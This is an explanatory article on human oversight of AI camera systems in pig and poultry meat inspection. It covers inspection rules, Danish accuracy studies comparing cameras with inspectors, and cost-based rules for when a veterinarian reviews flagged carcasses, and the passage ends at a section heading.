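# Human oversight of AI in food safety and animal welfare inspection

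## What is decided in a food safety or animal welfare inspection, and who decides it?

Meat inspection is the examination of farm animals and their carcasses, under public authority, to keep unfit meat out of the food supply. The officials who do it also look for diseases that could spread between farms and check that the slaughterhouse handles and kills its animals as the law requires. For about a century they have inspected by sight, touch and smell. Slaughterhouses and inspection agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the work, including cameras with software that recognises faeces or diseased lungs, video systems that monitor how workers treat the animals, and scoring models that suggest which plants to visit. Human oversight of such a system means that a person can check its output and change the result. How useful that power is varies a great deal with the time available,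 which is a day for some decisions and about three seconds for others. A carcass in a chiller can be held for a second opinion, but a conscious pig on a bleeding line needs immediate action.

Public officials and plant workers share the decisions. In Europe the central figure is the official veterinarian, whom the public authority appoints to inspect animals and meat and decide whether they are fit for food. Official auxiliaries, who are inspectors working under the veterinarian, do some of the inspection. The Food Standards Agency's *Digital twins report* describes how official veterinarians and meat inspectors in the United Kingdom carry out and record inspections under the agency's manual. Their US counterparts are the federal inspectors and public health veterinarians of the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. The plant's own workers also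 make many decisions. One of them, the animal welfare officer, is responsible for compliance with welfare rules but is not a public official.

### From the lorry to the health mark

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/627* (2019) sets the rules for inspecting pigs in European slaughterhouses, and Great Britain kept an amended version after leaving the EU. The first decision is based on "food chain information", a record the farm must send that covers such things as the pig's health and the medicines it has had. The slaughterhouse checks this record, and the official veterinarian verifies the check. If the record has not arrived within 24 hours of the pig's arrival, the veterinarian must declare all meat from that pig unfit for human consumption, even if the animal looks healthy.

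The next step is ante-mortem inspection, the examination of the live animal, which takes place within 24 hours of arrival and less than 24 hours before slaughter. The official veterinarian checks for signs of disease, drug residues and poor welfare, and for hides dirty enough to contaminate the meat. Plant staff or an official auxiliary may put an animal aside, and the veterinarian must then examine it clinically. A dirty pig needs cleaning before slaughter. If the veterinarian suspects a disease that could harm people or other animals, slaughter has to wait until after a detailed examination. If a pig is emaciated or shows clear signs of systemic disease, the plant kills it separately and the veterinarian declares it unfit for human consumption.

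Most of these decisions can take hours, and the cautious ones are easy to reverse because a deferred pig can still go to slaughter later. Passing a sick pig is not final either, because its carcass is inspected again after slaughter. Under US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, a pig whose condition is in doubt stays identified as a "suspect" until its carcass has had a final post-mortem inspection.

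Then the plant stuns the pig, usually with carbon dioxide or an electric current, so that it is unconscious when a worker cuts the blood vessels. Plant staff do almost all of the work at this stage. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1099/2009* (2009), only people with a certificate of competence may stun pigs, judge whether the stun has worked, or bleed them. The person responsible for stunning, or a nominated colleague, must check a representative sample of pigs for signs of consciousness between the end of stunning and death. A badly stunned pig outside the sample is detected only if somebody happens to notice it.

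When a check shows that a pig is not properly stunned, the person in charge of stunning must act immediately, without waiting for an official. The plant must also keep back-up equipment at hand in case the stunner breaks down. A second stun can make the pig unconscious again but cannot undo what it felt in between, and staff have little time to notice the problem because the pig goes to the scalding tank after bleeding. The animal welfare officer can require staff to fix a fault but reports directly to the plant's operator. Small slaughterhouses do not need an animal welfare officer; for pigs over 100 kg, the threshold is 5,000 a year. The official veterinarian does not report to the operator and, under the European Commission's rules, can respond to a welfare breach with measures ranging from giving an instruction to stopping production completely.

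Post-mortem inspection follows without delay. In the United States, inspectors examine the head, then the viscera (the internal organs), then the carcass. The Vermont Agency of Agriculture tells the state's inspectors, in its directive *Post Mortem Livestock Inspection*, that they should not normally omit any of these steps. Irish pig plants use four stations, one for the pluck (heart, lungs and liver), one for the stomach and gut, and two for the carcass, according to *Preliminary investigation into the development or acquisition of advanced digital post-mortem inspection*, a 2024 study for the Irish agriculture ministry by Duffy, Pinheiro and colleagues.

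Inspectors used to routinely cut into lymph nodes and feel organs. In the EU they now inspect mostly by eye. Knives and hands can carry bacteria from one carcass to the next, so the official veterinarian cuts or feels only where something suggests a risk and, since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1447* (2025), makes only the cuts relevant to that risk. The United States took a similar step in July 2026, when FSIS's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2026) came into force and ended the requirement to cut the lymph nodes under the jaw and feel the organs. The shift to visual inspection matters for automation because cameras cannot feel organs. Duffy and colleagues note that a meat sector needs visual-only inspection in place before it can use cameras to find disease.

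The time an inspector has to examine each animal depends on the speed of the line. Irish pig lines run at roughly 200 to 500 animals an hour, which leaves an inspector between 7 and 18 seconds for each pig at each station. The US limit is 1,106 an hour, or one pig every 3.3 seconds. Six plants with waivers have run at maximum speeds between 1,206 and 1,450 an hour, or up to one pig every 2.5 seconds. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (February 2026) proposed to remove the limit for plants in that system, where plant workers sort the animals and carcasses before federal inspectors see them. The inspector in charge would keep the power to slow the line.

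Difficult cases can take longer than 2.5 seconds, however. An inspector who finds a lesion that might make the meat unfit retains the carcass for a veterinarian, who can take minutes to decide or wait days for laboratory results. FSIS's *Post Mortem Inspection* (2020), a training text, explains that the plant must keep the carcass, organs and parts identifiable as one animal until the final decision. Until then, it also restricts washing and trimming, which could remove the evidence. Retention takes up chiller space and causes some delay, but is completely reversible.

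The veterinarian then has four options: pass the carcass, pass it after trimming, condemn part of it, or condemn all of it. In the United States, the public health veterinarian makes this decision, and FSIS's *Ante-Mortem and Post-Mortem Inspection and Disposition* (2025) is a refresher course for that role. Under the European Commission's rules on tuberculosis, the veterinarian condemns an organ and its lymph nodes if the nodes of that organ alone have a lesion, and the whole animal if several organs have similar lesions. Other grounds for condemnation leave more to judgement, such as when meat may be a risk to health "in the opinion of the official veterinarian". Condemnation becomes final once the carcass has gone for disposal.

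The health mark, an ink stamp or hot brand applied under the official veterinarian's supervision, shows that the meat has passed. The mark may go on before the result of the test for *Trichinella*, a parasitic worm, has come back, provided that the plant can trace every part and lets nothing leave until the result is negative. Once the meat has left the plant, only a recall can undo a wrong pass.

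### Decisions away from the line

Some decisions concern the whole plant. A food business must write a HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) plan that identifies hazards and controls them. Public auditors verify that staff follow the plan continuously and that it keeps meat as free as possible of faecal contamination and disease. Auditors often accept a plan tacitly, by finding no fault with it. The next audit can reverse that decision, but by then carcasses will already have been processed under the plan.

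Stopping or slowing production takes minutes. In Europe, the official on site can require a slower line when carcasses arrive contaminated and the plant fails to act effectively, and inspection then intensifies until the plant has regained control. The order is easy to lift, but its effects are harder to reverse because the plant loses output and live pigs wait longer in the pens.

A recall is slower and much less complete, because it takes days or longer and retrieves only food that people have not yet eaten. The company that sold the food normally carries out the recall, and the authority can press for one or, in the EU, order it.

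Finally, an agency decides which plants to audit and how often. The European Commission's rules base this on assessed risk, which covers health hazards, animal welfare in slaughterhouses, the type and volume of production, and the plant's past record. Officials, or a model that scores plants for them, can take weeks to make the choice and can revise it at any time. An unnecessary visit wastes a day for everyone involved. If the agency does not audit a bad plant, the mistake may go unnoticed until people fall ill.

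### Misses and false alarms

Any check on a pig or a carcass can flag a sound one (a false alarm) or clear an affected one (a miss). Sensitivity is the share of affected carcasses that the check detects, and specificity is the share of unaffected carcasses that it clears. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 pigs have a condition, and all 10,000 undergo a check with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%.

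| | Truly affected | Truly unaffected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 (false alarms) | 278 |
| Cleared | 20 (misses) | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Even with a specificity of 98%, most of the flagged carcasses are sound, and the share of false alarms grows as the condition gets rarer. PolicyRisk's *USDA Tells Pig Inspectors*, a summary of the 2026 FSIS rule, reports that FSIS put the share of US pigs condemned at post-mortem inspection in 2012–2023 at 0.062553%, or about 6 in 10,000. This figure counts the pigs that inspectors condemned, which may differ from the number that were truly unfit. With 6 affected pigs in 10,000 instead of 100, the same check would find about 5 of them and raise about 200 false alarms. A check that cleared every carcass would find none of the affected pigs but still be right 99.94% of the time, so a single accuracy figure is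 close to meaningless here.

Whoever sets up the check can usually make it flag more readily, which reduces missed problems but increases false alarms, or less readily, which does the reverse. The right setting depends on who is harmed by each error. When unfit meat gets through, the consumer is harmed first, and the plant loses money later if it has to recall the product. A wrongly condemned carcass costs the plant or the farmer money, depending on their contract. A wrong record may also harm the farmer, because the official veterinarian reports findings that began on the farm back to the farm. If inspectors overlook an infectious animal disease, farms that never sent pigs to that plant can also suffer losses.

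In checks on stunning, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a check misses a conscious animal, that animal is cut while conscious, whereas a false alarm leads to a second stun for an unconscious pig and a few seconds' delay for the plant. It would make sense to accept a great many false alarms to avoid misses.

Inspectors cannot see most of the bacteria that cause foodborne illness. A pig carrying *Salmonella* can look healthy both before and after slaughter. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) acknowledges in its overview *Meat inspection* that looking, feeling and cutting are not always suitable for detecting *Salmonella*, *Campylobacter*, virulent strains of *E. coli* or drug residues. In the US appeals court decision *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman*, Randolph (2000) wrote that inspection by the senses cannot detect such pathogens. Visible faeces on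 a carcass are a warning sign, but a clean surface is little evidence that the bacteria are absent. An ordinary camera cannot detect them either. Protection against these bacteria comes mainly from hygiene along the whole line and from laboratory tests on a small number of samples. Where European authorities do their own *Salmonella* sampling to verify a plant's results, they must take at least 49 random samples per slaughterhouse per year.

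### Three roles for a person

A person can decide every case, decide only the cases that another person or a system refers to them, or audit a system that decides alone. Meat inspection used all three arrangements before it introduced cameras.

In traditional post-mortem inspection, an inspector examines every carcass and makes a decision on each one. The inspector can correct both misses and false alarms, but is limited by fatigue and by having only a few seconds per carcass.

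Retention is a form of referral, in which the veterinarian sees only what the inspector has held back. Duffy and colleagues foresee a similar arrangement for AI, with cameras screening out low-risk animals so that people can concentrate on those with visible abnormalities. In the invented example, the veterinarian would examine 278 carcasses instead of 10,000 and could pass all 198 sound ones, but would never see the 20 misses. Referral therefore protects the farmer and the plant well, but protects the consumer much less.

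Auditing is already part of European poultry inspection, where lines can move more than three birds a second (about 12,000 an hour in Ireland). Slaughterhouse staff may assist with the inspection, while the official veterinarian or auxiliary personally checks a daily sample of organs and body cavities from each flock, and a random sample of the birds declared unfit. If the plant has a satisfactory system for separating abnormal birds and a long record of compliance, the authority may limit post-mortem inspection itself to a sample of each flock. An auditor can detect that a system is drifting and have it corrected, but usually too late for the birds already processed. Rare errors are also hard to find this way. An auditor who drew 300 carcasses at random from the 9,722 cleared by the invented check would have a slightly better than even chance of finding none of the 20 misses.

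The *Glickman* case concerned a move from one of these roles to another. In the late 1990s FSIS planned to let plant employees separate normal carcasses from abnormal ones, while federal inspectors watched them and examined random samples of what they had passed. The inspectors' union sued. Randolph, writing for the court, held that federal staff under this plan would be "inspecting people not carcasses", and that the meat inspection statutes require them to make the critical decision themselves. In the pig inspection system that FSIS runs today, plant workers sort first and a federal inspector then looks at every carcass, at up to 1,450 an hour in the plants with waivers.

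## What do the AI systems do, and how accurate are they beside human inspectors?

Cameras on slaughter lines do a small part of an inspector's job, because their software recognises only the few findings its developers trained it on. But it applies the same test to every image all day, however fast the line runs.

### From photograph to alert

The Danish Technological Institute's *Pig carcass AI vision checker* is a computer vision system that checks pig carcasses for faeces and machine oil. *Beyond human vision* (Alban, Lund and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of it. The 2024 version's cameras recorded near-infrared light as well as visible colour, and produced 24 images of each carcass. The 2025 version has 18 ordinary colour cameras and produces 36 images. The cameras sit on four towers around the line, and the carcass does not need to stop.

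To train the software, annotators, most of them professionals at the institute, first marked the contamination on thousands of photographs. The developers then trained two neural networks, statistical models with a very large number of adjustable values. One handles two views of the pelvic region and learned from 3,037 contaminated images. The other handles the remaining 22 views and learned from 1,626. Clean images were much more plentiful (27,330 for the pelvic network and 40,326 for the other), so each round of training used a new random selection of them.

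In each round, the network marks an image, and a program compares this with the human marking and adjusts the network's values to reduce the difference. According to Duffy and colleagues, this kind of training ends after a set number of rounds, or once the remaining difference is small enough. The network has then learned to reproduce the annotators' judgement, so if they missed a certain kind of stain, it will probably miss it too.

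On the line, the trained network scores each part of a new image for its resemblance to the contamination in the training set, and the system raises an alert if a score passes a threshold. In *Vision til kødkontrol*, Dam presented a poster on an early prototype that picked out a 2 by 6 mm faecal spot. Customers can set the minimum spot size that the current product reports, typically a few square millimetres. Leaving this choice to the plant matters because the plant pays for the extra work that a stricter setting creates.

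The alert appears on a monitor as a halo around the suspected spot. An operator then finds the spot on the carcass and removes it. The operator can easily overrule a false alarm after seeing that the skin is clean, but has no particular reason to look for a spot the system missed.

The plant can install the cameras before or after the official inspection, but they don't replace it. Alban, Lund and colleagues point out in *Validation of Computer Vision Systems for Detecting Meat Inspection Findings* that in the European Union, a vision system may only assist in the inspection of pigs and cattle. A sister product for cattle is already in commercial use on similar terms.

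### Sorting chickens

VetInspector goes further by classifying whole birds as fit or unfit for food. The Danish company IHFood developed it with Danish universities and the poultry industry for broilers (chickens raised for meat). In *VetInspector*, Majewski, Fagertun and colleagues list four inspection stations, which cover the outside of the bird, its viscera, hygiene and feet.

The viscera were the hardest part. Livers, hearts and lungs shift, overlap and vary naturally in size and colour, so the software has to separate them in the image before searching them for disease. Veterinarians classified pictures of about 4,000 sets of viscera to train it. Supervised veterinary students did the same for about 3,000 carcasses, and an official veterinarian and a pathologist advised on how severe each lesion was.

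The Danish food authority decided which lesions VetInspector should look for and how severe each must be for a bird to fail. The European Commission approved the system in September 2021. EU rules allow wider use of cameras for poultry than for pigs or cattle. Majewski and colleagues still describe VetInspector as a tool "in the hands of the official veterinarian", who remains responsible for the decision.

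When the developers checked the system's results, they also found a problem that affects every system of this kind. The veterinarians who had classified the pictures disagreed with one another about the lesions, their severity, and even which birds were unfit.

### How far inspectors disagree

Some disagreement is to be expected when three birds pass every second. Swedish records suggest that disagreement also depends heavily on what inspectors are looking for. Comin, Jonasson and colleagues (2023), in *Can we use meat inspection data for animal health and welfare surveillance?*, analysed seven years of findings from the country's 19 largest abattoirs, including those for 166,658 batches of pigs. A batch was a group of animals that one farm delivered to one abattoir on one day.

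If inspectors everywhere applied the same standard, the number of lesions they recorded would depend on the farm the pigs came from and hardly at all on the abattoir. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the variation in each finding was between farms and how much was between abattoirs. The table omits the remaining variation, which was between batches and individual animals.

| Finding in pigs | Share of carcasses | Variation between abattoirs | Variation between farms |
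|---|---|---|---|
| Pleurisy or pericarditis | 13.6% | 1.0% | 19.5% |
| Parasitic liver damage | 4.9% | 1.3% | 31.0% |
| Tail damage | 2.7% | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| "Other cause" | 1.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Chronic injury | 0.7% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| Acute injury | 0.6% | 17.9% | 1.6% |

The choice of abattoir made almost no difference to findings of pleurisy, an inflammation of the membranes around the lungs. For acute injuries, such as fresh bruises and fractures, the abattoir accounted for 11 times as much variation as the farm. The Swedish instructions did not specify how extensive an injury had to be before an inspector recorded it, and telling an old injury from a recent one can require a microscope. Comin and colleagues also mention line speed, lighting and how easily inspectors can see the carcass. Inconsistent recording matters to farmers because some findings reduce what they are paid.

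Some of the variation may reflect real differences in injuries rather than disagreement between inspectors. Pigs can hurt themselves on the lorry or in the abattoir's pens, so some abattoirs may receive or cause more fresh injuries than others. But comparing abattoirs cannot show how much two inspectors on the same platform differ. Sweden is also a favourable case for consistency, because all its inspectors have the same employer, use the same code list and receive regular training. Duffy and colleagues note that code lists differ substantially between EU countries and that some countries have no official list.

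Comin and colleagues distinguish systematic error in professional judgement, where everybody errs in the same direction, from noise, where judgements scatter. Software greatly reduces noise because the same image always gets the same score, but it does not reduce systematic error and can add some of its own. In *Validation of an automated system for at-slaughter assessment of footpad dermatitis* (2026), for example, a camera correctly identified foot sores on broilers but consistently measured them as slightly larger than human assessors did.

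### Estimating accuracy without a right answer

Researchers normally measure the accuracy of a check by comparing its results with a gold standard, a reference that they can treat as the truth. Meat inspection does not have one. Inspectors miss things, so if researchers used their verdicts as the reference, any dirt that the camera found and the inspector missed would count as the camera's mistake.

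Assuming that inspectors are always right can make an AI system look misleadingly inaccurate. In *Cameras and AI to enhance the meat inspection process*, Lund, Dam and colleagues calculated the pig system's specificity in two ways from the same 71,298 pigs. It was 93% when they treated the inspectors as always right and 97% when they allowed for the inspectors' own errors. Allowing for those errors therefore reduced the apparent false-alarm rate from 7% to 3%.

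Their method, Bayesian latent class modelling, treats the true state of each carcass as unknown, or latent, and infers it from the pattern of agreement between two imperfect checks. *Evaluation of sensitivity and specificity of routine meat inspection* (2010) applied it to Danish pigs long before camera systems came into use. Researchers also use it for infections that a single test can miss, as in *Evaluation of Non-Invasive Sampling Methods for Detection of Hepatitis E Virus*, a study of pigs in pens.

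As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 carcasses are contaminated. A camera has a sensitivity of 31.6% and a specificity of 97.9%, an inspector has a sensitivity of 22.0% and a specificity of 99.3%, and their errors are unrelated. The carcasses then fall into four groups.

| | Truly contaminated | Truly clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 70 | 1 | 71 |
| Only the camera flags it | 246 | 188 | 434 |
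| Only the inspector flags it | 150 | 62 | 212 |
| Neither flags it | 534 | 8,749 | 9,283 |

In a real plant, researchers see only the totals on the right. Each total depends on five unknowns: the share of carcasses that are contaminated (p), and the sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) of each check. For instance:

share that both flag = p × Se(camera) × Se(inspector) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp(camera)) × (1 − Sp(inspector))

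The four totals must add up to 10,000, so they provide only three independent facts, too few to determine five unknowns. The solution is to split the data into groups with different contamination rates, such as different days. If the accuracy of both checks stays the same throughout, each extra day adds three facts but only one unknown, that day's contamination rate. With 15 days there are 45 facts and 19 unknowns.

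In a Bayesian analysis, researchers start with a range of plausible values for each unknown and use the data to narrow it. A computer tries many combinations of values and records how well they fit the data. The Danish pig study used two runs of 500,000 steps each. This process gives a best estimate for each unknown and an interval that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold.

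The model's simplest form assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the two checks' errors are unrelated once the true state of the carcass is known. A large smear on the flank is easy for both a camera and a person to detect, but a small one in a fold of skin is hard for either. If both checks catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, they will agree more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. The model then overestimates both sensitivities because it attributes some of that agreement to accuracy.

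### Faeces on 69,215 pig carcasses

The main Danish study compared the 2024 version of the pig system with official inspectors at one abattoir over 16 working days. Both checked the same 69,215 carcasses for faecal contamination. The team published the full analysis in *Preventive Veterinary Medicine* in May 2025, and Alban and colleagues give these estimates from it:

| | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
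|---|---|---|
| Vision system | 31.6% (27.6–39.1%) | 97.9% (96.1–99.9%) |
| Meat inspectors | 22.0% (17.6–28.9%) | 99.3% (98.2–100%) |

Both the camera system and the inspectors missed most of the contaminated carcasses. The system found about 32 in every 100 and the inspectors about 22. The system also raised more false alarms, at 21 per 1,000 clean carcasses against the inspectors' 7. The intervals overlap a little for sensitivity and a lot for specificity, so the system's higher detection rate is better established than its higher false-alarm rate. The earlier 15-day analysis by Lund and colleagues found similar results, with sensitivities of 31% for the system and 20% for the inspectors.

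The system flagged 4,981 (7.5%) of the 66,811 carcasses that the inspectors had recorded as free of faeces. If its specificity is 97.9%, at most about 1,400 of these were false alarms, and the other 3,500 or so carried contamination that the inspectors had not recorded. This conclusion comes from the statistical model, not from a second look at the carcasses, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

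Machine oil caused some of the alerts. The system flagged 30% of the carcasses on which inspectors had recorded oil but no faeces, compared with 7% of those with neither, because it could not tell oil from faeces. Alban and colleagues do not consider this a major problem, since the plant has to remove both. They are right about cleaning the carcass, but the confusion would matter more if an official used the alerts to judge how well a plant controls faecal contamination.

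The inspectors' 22% measures what they recorded, which may be less than what they saw. In the earlier analysis, three inspectors shared a platform on a line running at 428 carcasses an hour, or one every 8.4 seconds, and also had to look for abscesses, injuries and other defects. An inspector who noticed a speck and had it trimmed without entering a code would count as having missed it. The camera had one task and recorded every result automatically.

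Low sensitivity is also less alarming when the specks are only a few square millimetres in size, and a study that counted only large smears would probably find higher sensitivity for both checks. Even so, the estimates suggest that a person at the end of the line is not a reliable safety net. If the two checks' errors were unrelated, together they would find 47 of every 100 contaminated carcasses, assuming someone acts on every flag from either check. Which flags should count and who should settle conflicts are separate decisions.

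The people behind the study have an interest in its outcome. Lis Alban, who presented it, works for both the University of Copenhagen and the Danish Agriculture & Food Council, an industry body. Several co-authors work for the institute that built the system, and the Danish Pig Levy Fund supported the earlier analysis. They have presented the results to the European Commission's expert group and would like EU law to allow wider use of cameras for pigs and cattle.

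The sensitivity of 31.6% is more believable because developers who wanted to flatter their product would be unlikely to publish such a low figure. Their interest in the result could do more harm in the comparison with inspectors. Alban and colleagues propose that a system should qualify if its results are acceptable compared with existing inspection. That test becomes easier the worse the inspectors perform, so a system could pass it while missing two thirds of the contamination.

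These numbers are for the 2024 version. The developers have since changed the cameras and are still retraining the networks, and Lund and colleagues report promising reductions in false alarms. The version now on sale may well be better, but a plant that buys it needs figures for that version.

### Scars from pleurisy

The same group did the same for chronic pleurisy, which leaves scars on the inside of the chest. In *Automated Detection of Chronic Pleurisy in Pigs*, Olsen, Lund and colleagues (2026) compared the results of three neural networks with inspectors' records for 85,413 carcasses over 15 days at Denmark's largest abattoir. The networks used 16 images per pig, eight of each half of the carcass.

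All three networks were more sensitive than the inspectors but less specific, at about 98% compared with close to 100%. This was the same trade-off as for faeces. The network that used the highest image resolution did best.

In the Swedish records, abattoirs hardly differed on pleurisy. Their inspectors could all be missing a similar share of cases, so this agreement does not show that they find most of them. The two studies come from different countries with different recording rules, so a similar share of missed cases is only a possible explanation.

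Mistakes about old pleurisy also have milder consequences than mistakes about faeces. Danish official inspection has not treated healed cases as relevant since June 2025. The findings still help farmers judge the health of their herds, for example when considering vaccination, and help abattoirs document the quality of spare ribs. A farmer can tolerate 2% false alarms if the trend over many batches is right, so there is little need for a person to check each result before it goes into the farm's report.

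### Why other tests report higher figures

Results elsewhere in the literature are much better than these. Duffy and colleagues report that vision systems generally exceed 80% in both sensitivity and specificity. The 2025 review *Non-Invasive Human-Free Diagnosis Methods for Assessing Pig Welfare at Abattoirs* lists sensitivities of 92.0% for pleurisy, 92.6% for pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) and 77.3% for the white "milk spots" that parasites leave on the liver.

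*Scoring Enzootic Pneumonia-like Lesions in Slaughtered Pigs* (Hattab, Porrello and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the more careful tests, using 441 pig lungs from a slaughter line. One veterinarian photographed each lung with a phone, and another examined it by sight and touch. The software found 222 of the 261 diseased lungs, a sensitivity of 85%, and correctly cleared 172 of the 180 healthy ones, a specificity of 96%.

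The photographs in that test were better than a fixed camera on a fast line can reliably take. The veterinarian stood within a metre of each lung and framed it to fill most of the picture. The researchers also left out lungs that chronic pleurisy had torn badly. Hattab and colleagues expect that getting suitable photographs will be the hardest part of automation on lines that handle more than six pigs a minute, and the line in Lund and colleagues' analysis handled seven.

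The lung lesions were also much bigger than the patches of faeces, which can cover only a few square millimetres of a whole pig. The lung software mostly missed small lesions. Of the 39 diseased lungs it missed, 34 had the lowest possible score, with disease in less than a quarter of one lobe, and it missed none of the lungs that scored 4 or more. Another study in the 2025 review found a sensitivity of 81.3% for lesions covering less than 2% of the lung and 100% for anything larger. Because the targets differed so much in size, comparing 85% with 31.6% does not show which system is better.

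Measured accuracy also depends on the reference used. Hattab and colleagues treated one veterinarian's examination as the truth, which is reasonable for someone who can handle the lung and take time over it. Many tests use a weaker reference: labels that people have drawn on the same kind of photographs used to train the software. A high score then means that the software's output matches the annotators' labels, and the software isn't penalized for missing anything that was invisible in the photograph or that the annotators overlooked. Such tests usually don't measure how an inspector on the line would have done with the same animals, so they cannot show whether the software is better or worse than current practice.

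Rare conditions are another problem. In the lung test, 59% of the lungs were diseased, far more than a typical inspector would see in a day. Most animals on a real line are healthy, so software has few examples of disease to learn from. Recchia, Scuri and colleagues, in *Application of computer vision for automated detection of different lesions*, found that their software outlined the organs in pig lungs better than it found the lesions on them, and suggested the shortage of diseased examples as a likely reason.

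Some high accuracy figures come from tests that didn't use hand-picked images. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in poultry processing* describes a scanner that inspected more than 100,000 chickens at 140 a minute and correctly classified over 99% of the wholesome birds and over 96% of the unwholesome ones. Judging a whole bird is probably easier than finding a speck on a pig, but the result shows that a vision system can be accurate at that speed.

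A system that works well in one plant may not work as well in another. According to Bittsánszky, Bilicki and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods*, lighting, camera position, line speed and the type of contamination all affect performance. They argue that neither laboratory accuracy nor validation at a single plant is enough, and they give most weight to tests that cover several shifts, days or plants and measure errors by what staff must do as a result. They consider carcass cameras among the most mature uses of AI in this field, but mainly for drawing an inspector's attention to possible problems, not for deciding alone.

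By that standard, the Danish studies are stronger than most. Each ran for about three weeks on working lines, included every kind of carcass that came past, and measured the inspectors as well as the machine. But each used data from one abattoir. The sensitivities of 22% for the inspectors and 31.6% for the camera depend on the particular line, the inspectors working there, and the camera's lamps and towers, so the gap could be wider at another plant, or absent.

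## When should a person overrule the system on whether meat is safe?

The right way to handle a carcass that a camera has flagged depends on the camera's accuracy, how likely the carcass is to be unfit, the consequences of each kind of mistake, and whether the person who reviews the flag would do any better.

### Condemn, pass or refer

Suppose a system estimates the probability that a carcass is unfit for food, p. If the plant passes the carcass, the expected loss is p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of letting an unfit carcass through. If the veterinarian condemns it, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), where C(false alarm) is the cost of destroying a sound one. Condemning is the cheaper choice when p is greater than

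C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

With invented costs of €200 for a false alarm and €1,800 for a miss, the threshold for disposal is 200 / (200 + 1,800), or 10%. A carcass with a 15% chance of being unfit should therefore go for disposal, even though it is probably sound. For an infectious disease that could close export markets, a miss might cost €99,800, which would lower the threshold to 0.2%.

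The third option is to refer the carcass to a person, who takes time and also makes mistakes. If the reviewer has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, referral is worthwhile when the cheaper of the two automatic choices has a higher expected loss than

C(review) + p × (1 − Se) × C(miss) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × C(false alarm)

Suppose that a review costs €10 and that the veterinarian's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. For a carcass with a 5% chance of being unfit, the expected loss is €90 from passing it, €190 from condemning it and €24 from referring it, so the veterinarian should see it. At 0.5%, passing costs €9 and referral about €20, so the carcass can pass without review. At 80%, condemning costs €40 and referral €84, so the carcass should be condemned without review. The veterinarian would wrongly pass one in 20 of the unfit carcasses, and those mistakes would cost more than the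 review saves in sound meat.

The range of probabilities that justifies a referral narrows as the reviewer gets worse:

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Refer when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful veterinarian | 95% | 95% | 1.2% and 64% |
| Hurried veterinarian | 80% | 90% | 2.1% and 31% |
| Someone as accurate as the Danish inspectors were on faeces | 22.0% | 99.3% | 2.9% and 12% |

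At these costs, a reviewer should get no referrals if their sensitivity and specificity add up to less than about 106%, compared with 100% for a coin toss.

The rule only works if p is a real probability. A network's raw score usually is not one, even when it ranks carcasses in the right order. Bittsánszky and colleagues therefore treat calibration as a separate requirement, meaning that about 100 of every 1,000 carcasses a system rates at 10% should turn out to be unfit. They want developers to consider recalibrating a system whenever it moves to a new plant, season or product. Meat inspection has no gold standard for counting how many of the 1,000 were unfit, so p will remain a rough figure. The costs are rough too, and a plant that chose them would have a reason to set C(miss) too low, because much of that cost falls on consumers.

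### Two imperfect checks on the same carcasses

When a camera and an inspector both check a carcass, the plant needs a rule for disagreements. The table shows how much the results depend on that rule. It applies the Danish estimates for faecal contamination to 10,000 carcasses, 200 of them contaminated, assuming that the two checks make unrelated errors.

| Act when | Contaminated carcasses found | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
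|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera flags | 63 | 137 | 206 | 23% |
| The inspector flags | 44 | 156 | 69 | 39% |
| Either flags | 93 | 107 | 273 | 25% |
| Both flag | 14 | 186 | 1 or 2 | 91% |

Compared with the inspector alone, acting on either flag finds 49 more contaminated carcasses and raises 204 more false alarms, or about four for each extra find. This is worthwhile if a false alarm is less than a quarter as bad as a miss. That is almost certainly true for faeces, because the operator only has to look at the skin and trim it if necessary. It would be worthwhile even at the invented costs for condemnation, although owners would lose 204 sound carcasses.

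Requiring both the camera and the inspector to flag a carcass almost eliminates false alarms but finds fewer contaminated carcasses than either does alone. A plant would in effect be using this rule if it ignored every camera alert about contamination that the inspector had not independently noticed.

An alert can also show a person where to look. The inspectors' 22% comes from people searching the whole carcass for several kinds of defect, whereas an operator following an alert from the Danish Technological Institute's system has only one spot to check. If that directed second look had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% (both invented), it would confirm 57 of the camera's 63 correct flags, far more than the 14 finds, and leave only about 10 false alarms. Lund and colleagues similarly recommend using the camera as an aid "subject to verification" by official inspectors. But checking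 alerts would not help with the 137 carcasses that the camera missed, so the inspector also needs to keep searching unflagged ones.

When the camera and the inspector tend to miss the same carcasses, together they find fewer than the table shows. Suppose half of the 200 contaminated carcasses have an obvious smear and the other half have a speck hidden in a fold. If the camera finds 60% of the smears and 3% of the specks, and the inspector finds 42% and 2%, their overall sensitivities are about the same as before, but together they find 82 contaminated carcasses instead of 93. In the worst case, the inspector finds nothing that the camera missed, and the total is 63.

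Researchers do not always allow for the possibility that two methods tend to make the same errors. *Accuracy of an AI-based automated plate reading mobile application* compared an app with people reading the same bacterial cultures, and its model treated their errors as independent. *Evaluation of fecal culture and fecal RT-PCR*, a study of an infection in dairy goats and sheep, used a model that allowed for related errors because both tests relied on a similar biological process. Allowing for related errors seems more appropriate for carcasses, since a camera and an inspector both depend on light from the outer surface. A laboratory test or feeling the liver by hand is more likely to catch what both have missed.

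### Borderline severity

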